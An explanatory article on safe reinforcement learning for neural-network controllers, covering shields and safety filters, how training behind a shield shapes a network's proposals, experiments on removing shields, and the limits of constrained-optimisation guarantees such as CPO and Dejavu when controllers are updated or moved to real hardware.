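# Unsafe behaviour introduced by updating and deploying neural-network controllers

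## Learned controllers, shields and the unsafe behaviour that remains

A neural-network controller is a trained function that maps a machine's observations to its next action, such as a steering angle, a motor torque or a valve setting. Engineers often run one behind a shield, a separate component that blocks or replaces actions it judges unsafe. Owners usually change the network after it was last checked, by retraining it for a new task or site and by converting the trained numbers into a program for particular hardware. Both steps can bring back unsafe choices that earlier training or an earlier proof had excluded. Sometimes the shield blocks those choices and nobody notices them, but sometimes it fails to stop them.

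### How a controller learns

Most controllers in this literature are trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. At each time step, the controller receives the current state, a description of the machine and its surroundings (such as position, speed or water level), and picks one of the available actions. The state then changes, partly by chance, and the controller receives a number called the reward. The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together form a Markov decision process. Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected return. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counted for less: r0 + γ·r1 + γ²·r2 + ..., where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. When the policy is a neural network, it is called a policy network, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers that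 determine which action it picks in each state.

This procedure does not rule out harmful actions. The network has to try actions before it can learn what they lead to, and some go wrong. A designer can subtract reward for accidents, but Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even a controller that has stopped experimenting and uses only its best estimates is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions. In a small demonstration in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained a network to cross a grid of slippery tiles beside lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for sliding into the lava. Averaged over five runs, the network without a shield reached a reasonable reward but kept sliding into the lava throughout training.

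### What a shield does

To build a shield, an engineer needs a statement of what must never happen and a model of how the surroundings can react. The model can be much cruder than the real world, as long as it includes everything that matters for safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), one of the earliest papers on shields, uses a hot-water tank as its running example. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Its inlet valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. The computed shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres if nothing drains, and closing the valve after that would be too late to prevent an overflow.

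An action can be unsafe long before any harm occurs. It is safe only if the controller can still avoid the harm afterwards, whatever the surroundings do. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to start braking well before it reaches the edge.

The computation starts by marking the bad states and works backwards. It marks every state in which each action the controller can take could lead to a marked state, depending on what the environment does, and repeats this step until there are no new states to mark. The unmarked states form what game theorists call the winning region. An action is safe if it leads only to unmarked states, and a state is safety-critical if at least one available action is unsafe.

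Control engineers call the same kind of component a safety filter and describe it in three parts. The tutorial *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) lists these as a fallback policy that can keep the system safe on its own, a monitor that decides whether a proposed action passes, and an intervention scheme that overrides the action if it doesn't.

### Masking, replacement and projection

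*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys 47 works that offer hard safety guarantees and sorts them by how the shield changes the action. In its notation, φ(s, a) is 1 if the shield's check has verified action a as safe in state s, and 0 otherwise.

In masking, the shield removes every action with φ(s, a) = 0 before the network chooses one. If the network assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action, masking sets the probability of the removed actions to 0 and divides the probability of each safe action by the total probability of all safe actions.

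With replacement, the network can choose any action, and the shield checks it. If φ(s, a) = 0, the shield instead sends the machine a random action from the safe set or the output of a backup controller, which might brake. Alshiekh and colleagues propose a less intrusive version in which the network outputs a ranked list of actions and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one.

Projection also comes after the network's choice. The shield solves a small optimisation problem to find the action closest to the proposed one among all actions with φ(s, a) = 1. If the network proposes a turn of 20 degrees and only turns up to 12 degrees are safe, the machine turns 12 degrees. This requires a sensible measure of distance between actions, which exists for steering angles but may not exist for a list such as "load, wait, unload".

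Alshiekh and colleagues call a shield preemptive if it acts before the controller chooses an action and post-posed if it acts afterwards; later papers use the terms pre-shield and post-shield. A preemptive shield masks actions, so it works only with a learning algorithm that accepts a mask. A post-posed shield can be added to any controller, even one that has finished training, without giving the network any information about the shield. An engineer can therefore update the controller's weights and keep the old shield unchanged.

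It also means that every step has a proposed action, which the network chooses, and an executed action, which reaches the machine. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) distinguishes the two in its notation, with a "proposal" policy for the learner and a performance measure that depends only on the executed actions. The distinction is harder to see under masking, because the network never outputs an unsafe action. The closest equivalent to a proposal is then the action with the highest score before masking, which may still be unsafe.

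### The guarantee in the ideal case

A shield keeps any controller safe, however it was trained, if the model is correct, the machine starts in a safe state and a safe action is always available. In Alshiekh and colleagues' argument, the winning region is constructed so that every state in it has at least one action that keeps the machine in the region, whatever the surroundings do. The shield allows only such actions, so a machine that starts in the region is still there after one step, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

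This proof does not depend on how the network arrives at its proposals. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák et al., 2026) defines a shield as a function that does not depend on the policy, and calls a shield strongly safe if it turns every policy into a safe one. That includes a carefully trained network, the same network after a faulty update, and a policy that picks actions at random. In control engineering, *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) similarly shows that a valid monitor and its fallback keep the system safe at all times under every task policy, from any certified starting point.

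These guarantees depend heavily on their conditions. Krasowski and colleagues require a conformant model, which covers all of the real system's safety-relevant behaviour. Alshiekh and colleagues count a run as a win for the controller if the surroundings depart from the model, so their proof gives no guarantee after such a departure. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield in the strict sense cannot be computed if no safe action exists. In that case, Pranger and Könighofer's software falls back on the least unsafe actions, which is sensible but gives up the original guarantee.

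Experiments agree with the theory under its assumptions. Krasowski and colleagues tested masking, replacement and projection on a simulated pendulum and a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. All the shielded controllers stayed safe, while the unshielded ones still violated the safety limits during training, even after learning had converged. But the tasks were low-dimensional, and the disturbances came from the same bounded set that the shield's model assumed. The results therefore confirm that the shields worked as proved, but give little information about how they would perform on a machine whose model is slightly wrong.

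The guarantee also changes when the designers accept some risk, as they often must, since few real machines can rule out every accident. Heck and colleagues give a simple example. A machine enters one of two states with equal probability, and each state offers a harmless action and one that certainly ends in disaster. The designers accept a 50 per cent chance of disaster overall. A network that takes the disastrous action in only one state meets this limit, but a network that takes it in both always ends in disaster. A single run reaches only one of the states, so the shield cannot distinguish between the two networks. If it allows the disastrous action in both states, the second network exceeds the limit. If it blocks the action in either state, it interferes with a network that takes the action only in that state and was therefore within the limit.

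Heck and colleagues prove from this that for any accepted risk strictly between 0 and 1, there are systems in which no shield can be strongly safe without interfering with some acceptable policy. They also build shields that stay strongly safe by blocking more actions. The widely used δ-shields compare an action's risk with the lowest achievable risk in each state, but they do not limit the total risk. The accident rate behind a δ-shield therefore still depends on the policy, and an update that makes the network take more of the permitted risks can raise it even when the shield works as designed.

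### A two-position example

The later sections return to a controller small enough to check on paper. A machine can be in one of two positions, A or B, and in each it can go straight or turn right. Its sensors report two numbers, the features x1 and x2. The controller has two weights, w1 and w2, and computes

d = w1·x1 + w2·x2

It turns right if d is above 0 and otherwise goes straight. Position A has features (1, 1) and a drop on the right. Position B has features (1, 0) and no drop, so either action is fine there and only A is safety-critical.

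If both weights are −0.5, d is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 at A. At B, the second feature is 0, so d is −0.5. The controller goes straight in both positions and is safe without any help.

A shield for this machine forbids the right turn at A and allows everything else. Going straight is then the only safe action at A, so masking, replacement and projection all make the machine go straight there. Real policy networks have far more weights than this toy machine, but in both, a single weight can affect the output in more than one situation. Here w1 enters the sum at both positions, so changing it to adjust the behaviour at B also changes the sum at A.

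### What "unsafe after an update" can mean

An update is any change to the weights after the last check. Suppose an update leaves w1 + w2 above 0. Then d is positive at A, and the network proposes a turn towards the drop. Whether or not the machine falls, this is residual unsafe behaviour, meaning unsafe behaviour that remains even though training, a proof or a shield was supposed to have removed it.

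| At position A | Proposed action | Executed action |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights, shield on or off | straight | straight |
| Updated weights, shield working | right | straight |
| Updated weights, drop missing from the shield's model | right | right |
| Updated weights, shield off | right | right |

When the shield works, the machine is no less safe than before, even though the update has made the network worse. A record of executed actions would show no change at A, since the machine goes straight there with both the old and the new weights. To see the difference, an engineer has to log the network's proposals, or at least how often the shield intervenes. For replacement and projection, Krasowski and colleagues report the intervention rate, which is the share of steps in which the shield altered the action. This rate slightly overstates how often the network proposes unsafe actions,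 because their safety check never passes an unsafe action but may reject a safe one that it cannot verify.

An unsafe action that reaches the machine with the shield on is more serious. If the shield has an absolute guarantee, one of the conditions for that guarantee has failed. In the example, the shield's model does not include the drop. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists what a working filter needs besides correct mathematics: fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the machine can perform, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. None of these is a property of the network. The update still contributed to the unsafe action, because the gap in the model at A would have done no harm with the original weights.

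The last row of the table covers networks that run without a shield, either because it was removed or because the real machine never had one. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) warn that a policy trained to be optimal may violate safety when a robot runs it unprotected, either because the simulation differed from reality or because training imposed no hard safety limits. A network trained behind a shield may also be unsafe without it, because the network may come to depend on the shield's corrections. Alshiekh and colleagues considered penalising the network whenever the shield had to correct a proposal. They write that even then, nothing guarantees that the final policy is free of unsafe actions, and the shield has to stay active after learning ends.

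## What a network learns while a shield corrects its actions

Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the shield has to stay on after training. This is because a network learns from records of actions and their consequences, and a shield changes the consequences. Whether the network stops proposing unsafe actions depends on which action goes into the record and on whether a correction reduces the reward.

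### One training step

Suppose the two-position machine is at A, where the drop is on the right, and the network proposes a right turn. The shield rejects it and sends "straight" to the motors. The machine passes A safely and earns a reward of, say, 1. The learning algorithm then stores a record of the state, an action, the reward and the next state, and later uses such records to adjust the weights. Only the action entry requires a design choice, because the network proposed a right turn but the machine went straight.

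Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to fill in the training record when a shield corrects an action. The "naive" record pairs the proposed action with the reward that the executed action earned. The "adaption penalty" record does the same but subtracts a penalty for the correction. The "safe action" record holds the executed action instead of the proposed one. The "both" option stores two records after each correction, a penalised one for the proposed action and an ordinary one for the executed action.

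Many algorithms use these records to estimate the value of each action, which is the return the controller can expect after taking it. Each record moves the estimate for the recorded action a little towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Let d, whose sign decides the turn at A, be the estimated value of turning right minus that of going straight. Suppose the reward is 1 for passing A safely and −10 for a fall, with a penalty of 0.5 for a correction. This example ignores later rewards and assumes that the network tries both actions from time to time.

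| Record after a proposed right turn at A | Value of "right" approaches | Value of "straight" approaches | d at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, the machine falls | −10 | 1 | −11 |
| Proposed action, full reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Proposed action, reward minus penalty | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Executed action only | no data | 1 | not determined |
| Both | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

Without a shield, falls during training push d far below zero. With naive records, a proposed right turn gets the same reward as going straight, because the machine goes straight either way. So d settles at 0, and nothing in training pushes the network away from the drop. A tiny change in w1 made for position B can then tip d above zero. The penalty restores a preference for going straight, but the margin is only as large as the penalty the engineer picked.

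If the algorithm stores only executed actions, it never gets data on turning right at A, so its estimate for that turn depends only on the starting weights and the experience at B. Masking can have the same effect. Krasowski and colleagues describe how a masked deep Q-network, a common value-estimating network, chooses only among safe actions and excludes unsafe ones when estimating the value of the next state. If the network overrates the right turn at A, it gets no data there to correct the error.

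Some algorithms adjust the probabilities of actions directly instead of estimating values. For these, recording the shield's action, "straight", does help, because raising the probability of one action lowers the probability of the others. But many of these algorithms are on-policy, so their calculations assume that the current network chose the recorded actions, which is false when the shield chose one of them.

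### Which record works best with the shield on

Krasowski and colleagues compared the four records on the simulated quadrotor from their benchmark, leaving out masking because it involves no corrections. The penalty was a simple constant, yet it gave the highest reward and the lowest intervention rate under both replacement with random safe actions and projection. Networks trained with it also earned a higher average reward than the unshielded networks.

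Storing the executed action, alone or together with the penalised proposal, helped under projection but hurt under replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest this is because replacement changes the action more. A random safe action is often one the network would hardly ever choose, so it is a poor example of the network's own behaviour. The problem was most visible with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular on-policy algorithm.

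The low intervention rate is good evidence that the penalised networks proposed fewer unsafe actions in the states they visited, but weaker evidence about how they would behave without the shield. The shield stayed on throughout the benchmark and kept the quadrotor in a region that an unprotected network might soon leave. Krasowski and colleagues also warn that a penalty may need careful tuning on other tasks, or may fail altogether if the network finds an unintended way to collect reward.

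### Removing the shield after training

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the shield is removed. They used a computer game in which two snakes move through a maze of corridors. A snake wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off its opponent. At each crossing, the shield calculates the risk of a collision within the next 15 steps for every corridor and blocks the corridors whose risk is above a threshold. If all of them are too risky, it leaves the safest one open.

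Four deep Q-networks each trained for 270,000 steps under different conditions. The first had no shield. The second had a strict shield, which blocked every corridor with a collision risk above 1 per cent. The third had the same shield and also lost 100 points of reward for each blocked action. The fourth had the same penalty but a loose shield, which blocked only corridors with a risk above 50 per cent. The rewards encouraged risky play, because winning earned 100 points, including by cutting off the other snake, and an apple earned only 10. After training, each network played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict one.

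| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Loose shield with penalty | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, the four networks were hard to tell apart, as chance could produce gaps of up to 19 wins in 1,000 games. When the shield was removed, the network trained with the strict shield won 208 fewer games, while the network trained without a shield won 43 fewer.

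A snake can also lose because its opponent finishes the apples first, so wins don't exactly measure accidents. Könighofer and colleagues also counted collisions, pausing training every 10,000 steps to play 1,000 games without a shield. In these games, the networks trained with a shield collided more often than the one trained without.

The penalty closed less than half of the gap between the strictly shielded network and the unshielded one. Könighofer and colleagues think the penalty may come too early for the network to learn the right lesson. An unshielded snake loses points for the move that ends in a crash, whereas the shield penalises a move that might lead to a crash several steps later. When the rewards favoured apples over attacks, however, the strict shield with the penalty clearly reduced collisions in unshielded play.

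The size of the penalty mattered a great deal in a drone experiment. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained PPO controllers to fly a simulated drone along a figure-eight. The drone had to stay in an area 5 per cent smaller than the figure, so following the path perfectly meant breaking a limit. Their safety filter predicts the flight over the next 20 time steps and makes the smallest correction that keeps the drone within its limits. During training, they subtracted α times the squared size of the correction from the reward, varying α from 0.1 to 100. They also started each flight from a state that the filter could certify as safe.

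Each version was trained five times and tested from 100 starting points, with a highest possible return of 250. With the penalty set to α = 1, the controllers averaged 214.1 with the filter, the best result, but only 31.2 without it. With α = 10 they averaged 210.7 in both cases, although the results without the filter varied widely. With α = 100 they averaged 202.4 with the filter and 202.3 without it. An engineer who compared only the results with the filter would therefore have chosen α = 1, one of the two settings whose returns fell sharply without it.

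Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that every controller, even those with a good return without the filter, broke the limits once the filter was removed, though less often with larger penalties. They also flew a real drone five times with each controller, but kept the filter on. In those flights, training with the filter raised the return by up to 20 per cent over training with neither a filter nor a penalty.

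In *Guided by Guardrails*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025) trained networks to steer a small wheeled robot past an obstacle to a goal, using ten random seeds for each version. A network trained behind a filter, with no penalty for corrections, reached the goal reliably while the filter was on. Without the filter, the robot drove into the obstacle, both in simulation and on the real machine. The network's value estimates were high inside the obstacle when the robot faced the goal. This is the problem at position A on a larger scale. During training, the filter had always steered the robot around the obstacle, so heading straight for it had led to the goal and the network had learned to value it highly.

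### Gradual removal

A designer who eventually wants to do without the shield can remove it gradually, so that the network experiences the consequences of its unsafe proposals a few at a time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) compared gradual with sudden removal in six simulated grid tasks where the controller sees only part of the state. In one task, it must reach an exit while avoiding a robot outside its field of view. The networks trained for 5,000 episodes, each with at most one safety violation. After 1,000 episodes, Carr, Junges and colleagues either switched the shield off or began to apply it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0.

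Across the six tasks, networks without a shield averaged 3,153 violations during learning and 1,023 afterwards. The averages were 1,867 and 502 when the shield was removed suddenly, and 27 and 5 when it was removed gradually. Networks whose shield was always on had no violations.

Suddenly removing the shield still left these networks safer than ones that had never had it, the opposite of what happened in the snake game. An important difference is that Könighofer and colleagues tested networks with fixed weights, while Carr and colleagues let theirs keep learning for 4,000 episodes after switching the shield off, so the networks could learn from their new accidents. The grid tasks also offered very little reward to learn from. In one of them, random moves without a shield reached the goal only about 1 per cent of the time. In another, they led to a crash after about 12 steps on average, whereas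 shielded random moves reached the goal after about 47. A network that started with the shield had therefore seen far more successful episodes by the time the shield was removed.

Guerrier and colleagues instead faded out their filter by having the robot, when near the obstacle, carry out a weighted average of the filter's and the network's actions. The filter's weight fell to zero by the end of training. The network first learned to reach the goal, much like the one trained behind a permanent filter. Later, as its own actions gained weight, its value estimates for positions inside the obstacle turned negative, and the network learned to steer around the obstacle. By the end, it reached the highest possible reward without the filter and rarely came close enough to the obstacle to activate the filter.

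Both methods work because they let some unsafe actions through. A shield that applies with probability 0.5 misses half of the unsafe proposals, and the average of a safe action and an unsafe one may be unsafe. Such actions are acceptable in a simulator but much less so on a real machine that has to learn at a new site. Carr and colleagues suggest removing the shield when it is overcautious and the states it forbids are unfortunate but not safety-critical.

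### A humanoid robot without its filter

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim that a network can take over the work of its filter. In *CBF-RL*, they trained a humanoid robot with a filter correcting its actions, then ran it without one because such a robot has limited onboard computing power and noisy estimates of its own state.

The filter uses a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is at least 0 wherever the machine is safe. In the simplest case, h is the distance to an obstacle. The filter lets h shrink no faster than α·h per second, where α is now a positive constant that the designer picks. The robot can therefore approach quickly from far away but has to slow down as it gets closer. With α = 2, a robot half a metre from a wall may approach at up to 1 metre per second. If the network proposes 1.5, the filter reduces it to 1.

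The network also loses reward for such a proposal, and this penalty has two parts. The first is the amount by which the proposal breaks the speed rule, here 0.5. The second grows with the difference between the proposed and corrected velocities but never exceeds 1, and is about 0.63 in this example with the scale that Yang and colleagues used. The penalty is therefore larger for a badly wrong proposal than for a slightly wrong one, whereas a constant penalty would be the same for both.

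The parts of this method were tested separately on a simple simulated task in which a point has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. Each version ran in over 1,000 random environments. The network trained with both the filter and the penalty succeeded in 99.0 per cent of them with the filter on and 92.7 per cent with it off. The network trained with the filter alone succeeded in 98.8 per cent with the filter on but 38.7 per cent with it off, which is lower than the 51.4 per cent for a network trained with neither.

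The penalty greatly improved the network's performance without the filter, but even the best version failed in 7.3 per cent of environments without its filter, compared with 1.0 per cent with it. Training with the filter added little in this test. When run without a filter, a network trained with only the penalty succeeded 91.9 per cent of the time, less than one percentage point below the combined method. The filter helped more when the researchers added random disturbances to the motion. In that case, networks run without a filter succeeded 91.7 per cent of the time if trained with the combined method and 87.6 per cent if trained with the penalty alone. The filter also prevented accidents during training, which the penalty alone cannot do.

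In Guerrier and colleagues' task, by contrast, a network that had only a penalty learned neither to reach the goal nor to avoid the obstacle. A collision did not end the episode, so a robot could stay in the unsafe area and keep collecting negative rewards. Ordinary training without a filter failed too. Whether a penalty is enough on its own seems to depend heavily on how the task is set up.

The humanoid was a Unitree G1, trained entirely in simulation. For walking, h was the distance to the nearest obstacle, modelled as a cylinder during training. For stairs, h was the distance between the moving foot and the next riser. When Yang and colleagues gave the real robot velocity commands that would have led to a collision, it changed its speed and direction to avoid the obstacles. It also climbed wooden steps 14 centimetres high without seeing them. Indoors, it climbed steps 30 centimetres high,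 where a robot trained without the barrier method caught its foot and stumbled. Outdoors, it climbed two kinds of concrete stairs.

These tests show that a network can transfer useful safe behaviour to a real, complicated machine. Yang and colleagues do not report how many attempts they made, so the tests do not give a failure rate. If the humanoid failed as often as the simulated point did without its filter, a handful of runs could easily include no failures.

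The mathematical proof covers a simplified system, a point that moves at exactly the commanded velocity, with a controller that obeys the barrier condition everywhere. It shows that the condition still gives such a controller nearly the same protection when the simulator advances in small time steps instead of continuously. A filtered controller obeys the condition by construction, but nobody has proved that the trained network obeys it without the filter, and the results on the simple task suggest that it sometimes doesn't.

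### Keeping the same shield on

This dependence does no harm if the shield is always there. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues assume it is, and judge their controllers mainly by how they fly with the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proves that a network can learn behind a filter, without any information about it, and still reach the best performance that safety allows.

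They treat the filter as part of the environment. Here φ(s, a) is the action that the filter sends to the machine when the network proposes a in state s (Krasowski and colleagues used φ for a yes-or-no check). The network learns in a "filtered" decision process, where proposing a has the consequences of φ(s, a) and earns the reward r(s, φ(s, a)). This is the naive record again, with the reward credited to the proposed action.

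The theorem requires a perfect filter, which always outputs a safe action and leaves the network's proposal unchanged if it is already safe. Safe actions are again those that keep the machine in the winning region.

The filter does not change the behaviour of a policy that proposes only safe actions, so the best filtered policy must earn at least as much reward as the best safe one. It cannot earn more, because the machine carries out only safe actions under the filter and so is itself following a safe policy. The two must therefore earn the same reward. Oh and colleagues also prove that the machine stays safe throughout training, and that any algorithm guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems of this kind also converges on the filtered version. In simulated tests on a standard set of safety tasks, they saw no violations during training, and the final performance was as good as or better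 than that of unfiltered networks.

This theorem is compatible with a network that proposes the drop at position A. "Right" and "straight" both make the machine go straight and earn the same reward, so both proposals are optimal in the filtered process. The experiments on shield removal concern the network's proposals, which the theorem's guarantee about executed actions does not cover.

Besides a perfect filter, the proof requires every training episode to start in a safe state, the rewards to be bounded, and the environment and filter to stay the same over time. The finished network must also run behind the same filter. Real filters are rarely perfect because they often reject safe actions that they cannot verify. Such a filter can still keep the machine safe, but it may rule out the best safe behaviour.

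As with any shield, the safety part of the theorem covers every network that an update might produce, provided the filter is still correct for the site. But changing the filter can reduce performance even when safety holds. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' simulation, controllers trained with neither a filter nor a penalty averaged a return of 222.1 when they flew without the filter and 200.2 when they flew with it, because they had never learned to work with its corrections.

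## What a guarantee from training says about the deployed controller

Some training methods provide a guarantee about the network itself, so safety doesn't depend entirely on a shield. Each guarantee limits a specific quantity under certain conditions. For example, it may limit the average number of accidents per run in one simulator when the network draws its actions at random. Installing the network on a real machine can change all of those conditions.

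### A limit on average cost

Most of these methods start from a constrained Markov decision process. This is an ordinary decision process in which each step also has a cost, such as 1 for touching an obstacle and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J(π) is the expected return, J_C(π) is the expected total cost, and d is a limit that the designer picks.

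"Expected" means averaged over many episodes. With a limit of 0.1 violations per episode, a controller can cause 1,000 violations in 10,000 episodes and still meet the limit. The average is the same whether 1,000 episodes have one violation each or 100 episodes have ten each.

The violations may also all happen in the same place. Suppose each episode places the two-position machine once, at A in one episode out of ten and at B in the rest. A controller that always turns right at A falls over the drop every time it is there, but it averages only 0.1 falls per episode and so meets the limit. If the owner moves the machine to a site where A comes up in half of the episodes, the controller averages 0.5 falls per episode with the same weights.

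Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a stricter version, which requires the expected cost from every starting state to stay within the limit. The controller above fails this test because its expected cost from A is 1, but a controller that falls on one in ten visits to A still passes.

Many papers also discount later costs, as well as later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 100 counts as about 0.37 of a violation, and one at step 500 counts as less than 0.01. A limit of 0.1 on the discounted total can therefore allow many more actual violations if they come late in the episode.

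### Constrained Policy Optimization

An owner who keeps retraining a machine while it is in use needs the cost to stay within the limit after every update, not just at the end of training. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm, CPO, designed to do this.

The difficulty is that a new policy's cost depends on the states it will visit, while the algorithm has records only of the old policy. CPO takes the states that the old policy visited and estimates how much cost the new policy's actions would add there. The estimate is good if the two policies behave almost alike, so CPO also limits the size of each update. The average difference between the old and new action probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, must not exceed a small number δ. Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy then satisfies

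J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

The quantity ε is the most that the expected cost can change, in any state, when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses all the later ones, compared with following the old policy throughout.

This bound can be very loose. If γ is 0.99, δ is 0.01 and ε is 0.1, it permits an excess of about 140 over the limit. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost of any controller is at most 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the bound doesn't exclude any controller. Making δ 10,000 times smaller reduces the excess to 1.4, but each training update then changes the controller very little. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that provably keeps the cost within the limit, but they didn't use it because its steps would be too small in practice.

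The program that Achiam and colleagues ran departs further from the theorem. It uses linear approximations of the reward and the cost and a quadratic approximation of the divergence, all estimated from a finite number of runs. It then shortens the step until the estimated cost is within the limit. If the approximate problem has no solution, it takes a recovery step chosen only to reduce the cost. In most of their experiments, they also built in a margin by adding the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost. The theorem applies to an exact solution of the update problem with the true costs, so it doesn't strictly cover the networks that the program produces.

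In simulation, CPO still kept the cost close to the limit for a point-like robot, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid. In the simplest tasks, the cost settled almost exactly at the limit. This is a good result for the algorithm, but any change that raises the cost even slightly will push the finished controller over the limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) reports that policy optimisation methods are often unstable near the limit, and proposes a penalty that grows as the network approaches it.

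In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) tested CPO as a way of updating a controller while it is in use. They ran it 20 times on each of three simulated benchmarks, starting from a safe policy. CPO achieved the highest reward of the four methods they compared, but it frequently deployed policies that exceeded the cost limit. They point out that this is consistent with the theorem, which limits only the size of a violation, so every policy in the sequence may exceed the cost limit.

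### Averages, high probability and every state

Tangri and Calliess's own method, Dejavu, offers a stronger guarantee. A controller already known to be safe keeps running the real machine while a replacement trains in simulation. Dejavu then uses recorded runs of the old controller to estimate the replacement's cost on the real machine. If the old controller took a recorded action with probability 0.2 and the replacement would have taken it with probability 0.4, the action gets a weight of 2. The weights multiply along the run, so costs count for more if the replacement would have been more likely to incur them. The replacement takes over only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is below the limit.

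Every such test has some chance of passing an unsafe controller, and these chances add up over many updates. Dejavu therefore divides a fixed error allowance among the tests. In the simplest scheme, the first test gets half of the allowance, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth and so on, so the total never exceeds it. In the experiments, the allowance was 7.5 per cent, with another 2.5 per cent for the chance that the initial controller was unsafe. The probability that all deployed controllers meet the limit is therefore at least 90 per cent.

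But the limit still applies to an average. If it is 0.1 violations per episode, the machine may have 1,000 violations in 10,000 episodes even when every test has given the right answer. "High probability" here describes how sure the engineer can be about the average, not how likely a single run is to be free of violations.

A guarantee about single runs has to limit the chance of a violation as the machine moves from state to state. Suppose that in every safe state, the chance of a violation in the next step is at most p. Over N steps, the chance of at least one violation is then at most

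1 − (1 − p)^N

The table gives this upper bound for a controller that makes 20 decisions a second.

| Risk per step | One minute | One hour | 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.2% | 51% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.12% | 6.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0012% | 0.07% | 6.9% |

A risk of one in a million per step can make an accident almost certain within 100 hours. The calculation is also valid only if the one-step bound holds in every safe state. A bound on the average risk across states isn't enough, because a run can spend a long time in an unusually dangerous state.

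*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) shows one way to stop the risk from growing without end. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the bound comes from samples and holds with a stated confidence.) The proof applies a one-step bound, which covers all states, at each step until the system reaches a target set that it never leaves, so only a finite number of steps contribute to the risk. A shield with an absolute guarantee has p = 0, so the length of the run doesn't matter as long as the shield's assumptions hold.

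### Random actions in training, top-scoring actions in use

CPO's theorem bounds the cost of a policy that draws each action at random from a set of probabilities. This randomness lets the network explore during training. In deployment, engineers often switch it off and always take the highest-scoring action, which produces a different policy with a different cost, even though the weights are the same.

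Suppose the two-position machine now draws its actions at random and is at A in 15 per cent of episodes. If it turns right at A with probability 0.6, it averages 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09 falls per episode and meets a limit of 0.1. If it always takes the more probable action, it turns right every time and averages 0.15 falls, which exceeds the limit. But if the probability of turning right is 0.4, always taking the more probable action reduces the average from 0.06 falls to none. An engineer therefore can't infer from the guarantee for random actions whether switching to the more probable action will make the machine safer or more dangerous.

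Direct measurements of this switch are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from Zubia and colleagues, who used a trained "guide" network to protect a new "student" network while it learned. The guide took over as soon as the student incurred a cost. A student without randomness kept repeating the same action, which made it much more likely to reach states from which the guide could not recover. Zubia and colleagues therefore had to add strong random noise to the student's actions during training. This shows that randomness can affect safety, but the evidence is from a network that was still learning.

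Dejavu also depends on randomness in the old controller. If that controller always takes its top-scoring action, the recordings contain no examples of the other actions, and weighting the recordings can't reveal how those actions would have performed. An engineer using such a test has to keep some randomness in the running machine, which may itself be risky.

### From simulation to hardware

Physics simulators only approximate contact and motion, as Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of self-improving robots. A controller can therefore meet its cost limit in the simulator but exceed it on the real machine.

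The theorem in Zubia and colleagues' paper gives conditions under which this can't happen. The two environments must have the same actions, and each state of the new environment must translate to a state of the training environment without losing anything that affects future costs. The new environment's dynamics, meaning how its states respond to actions, must lie in a bounded range, and its cost limit must be at least as high as the training limit. Under these conditions, there is a distance δ such that a policy that is safe for all dynamics within δ of the training environment's is also safe in the new environment. Here δ measures a difference in dynamics, whereas in CPO it measures the size of an update.

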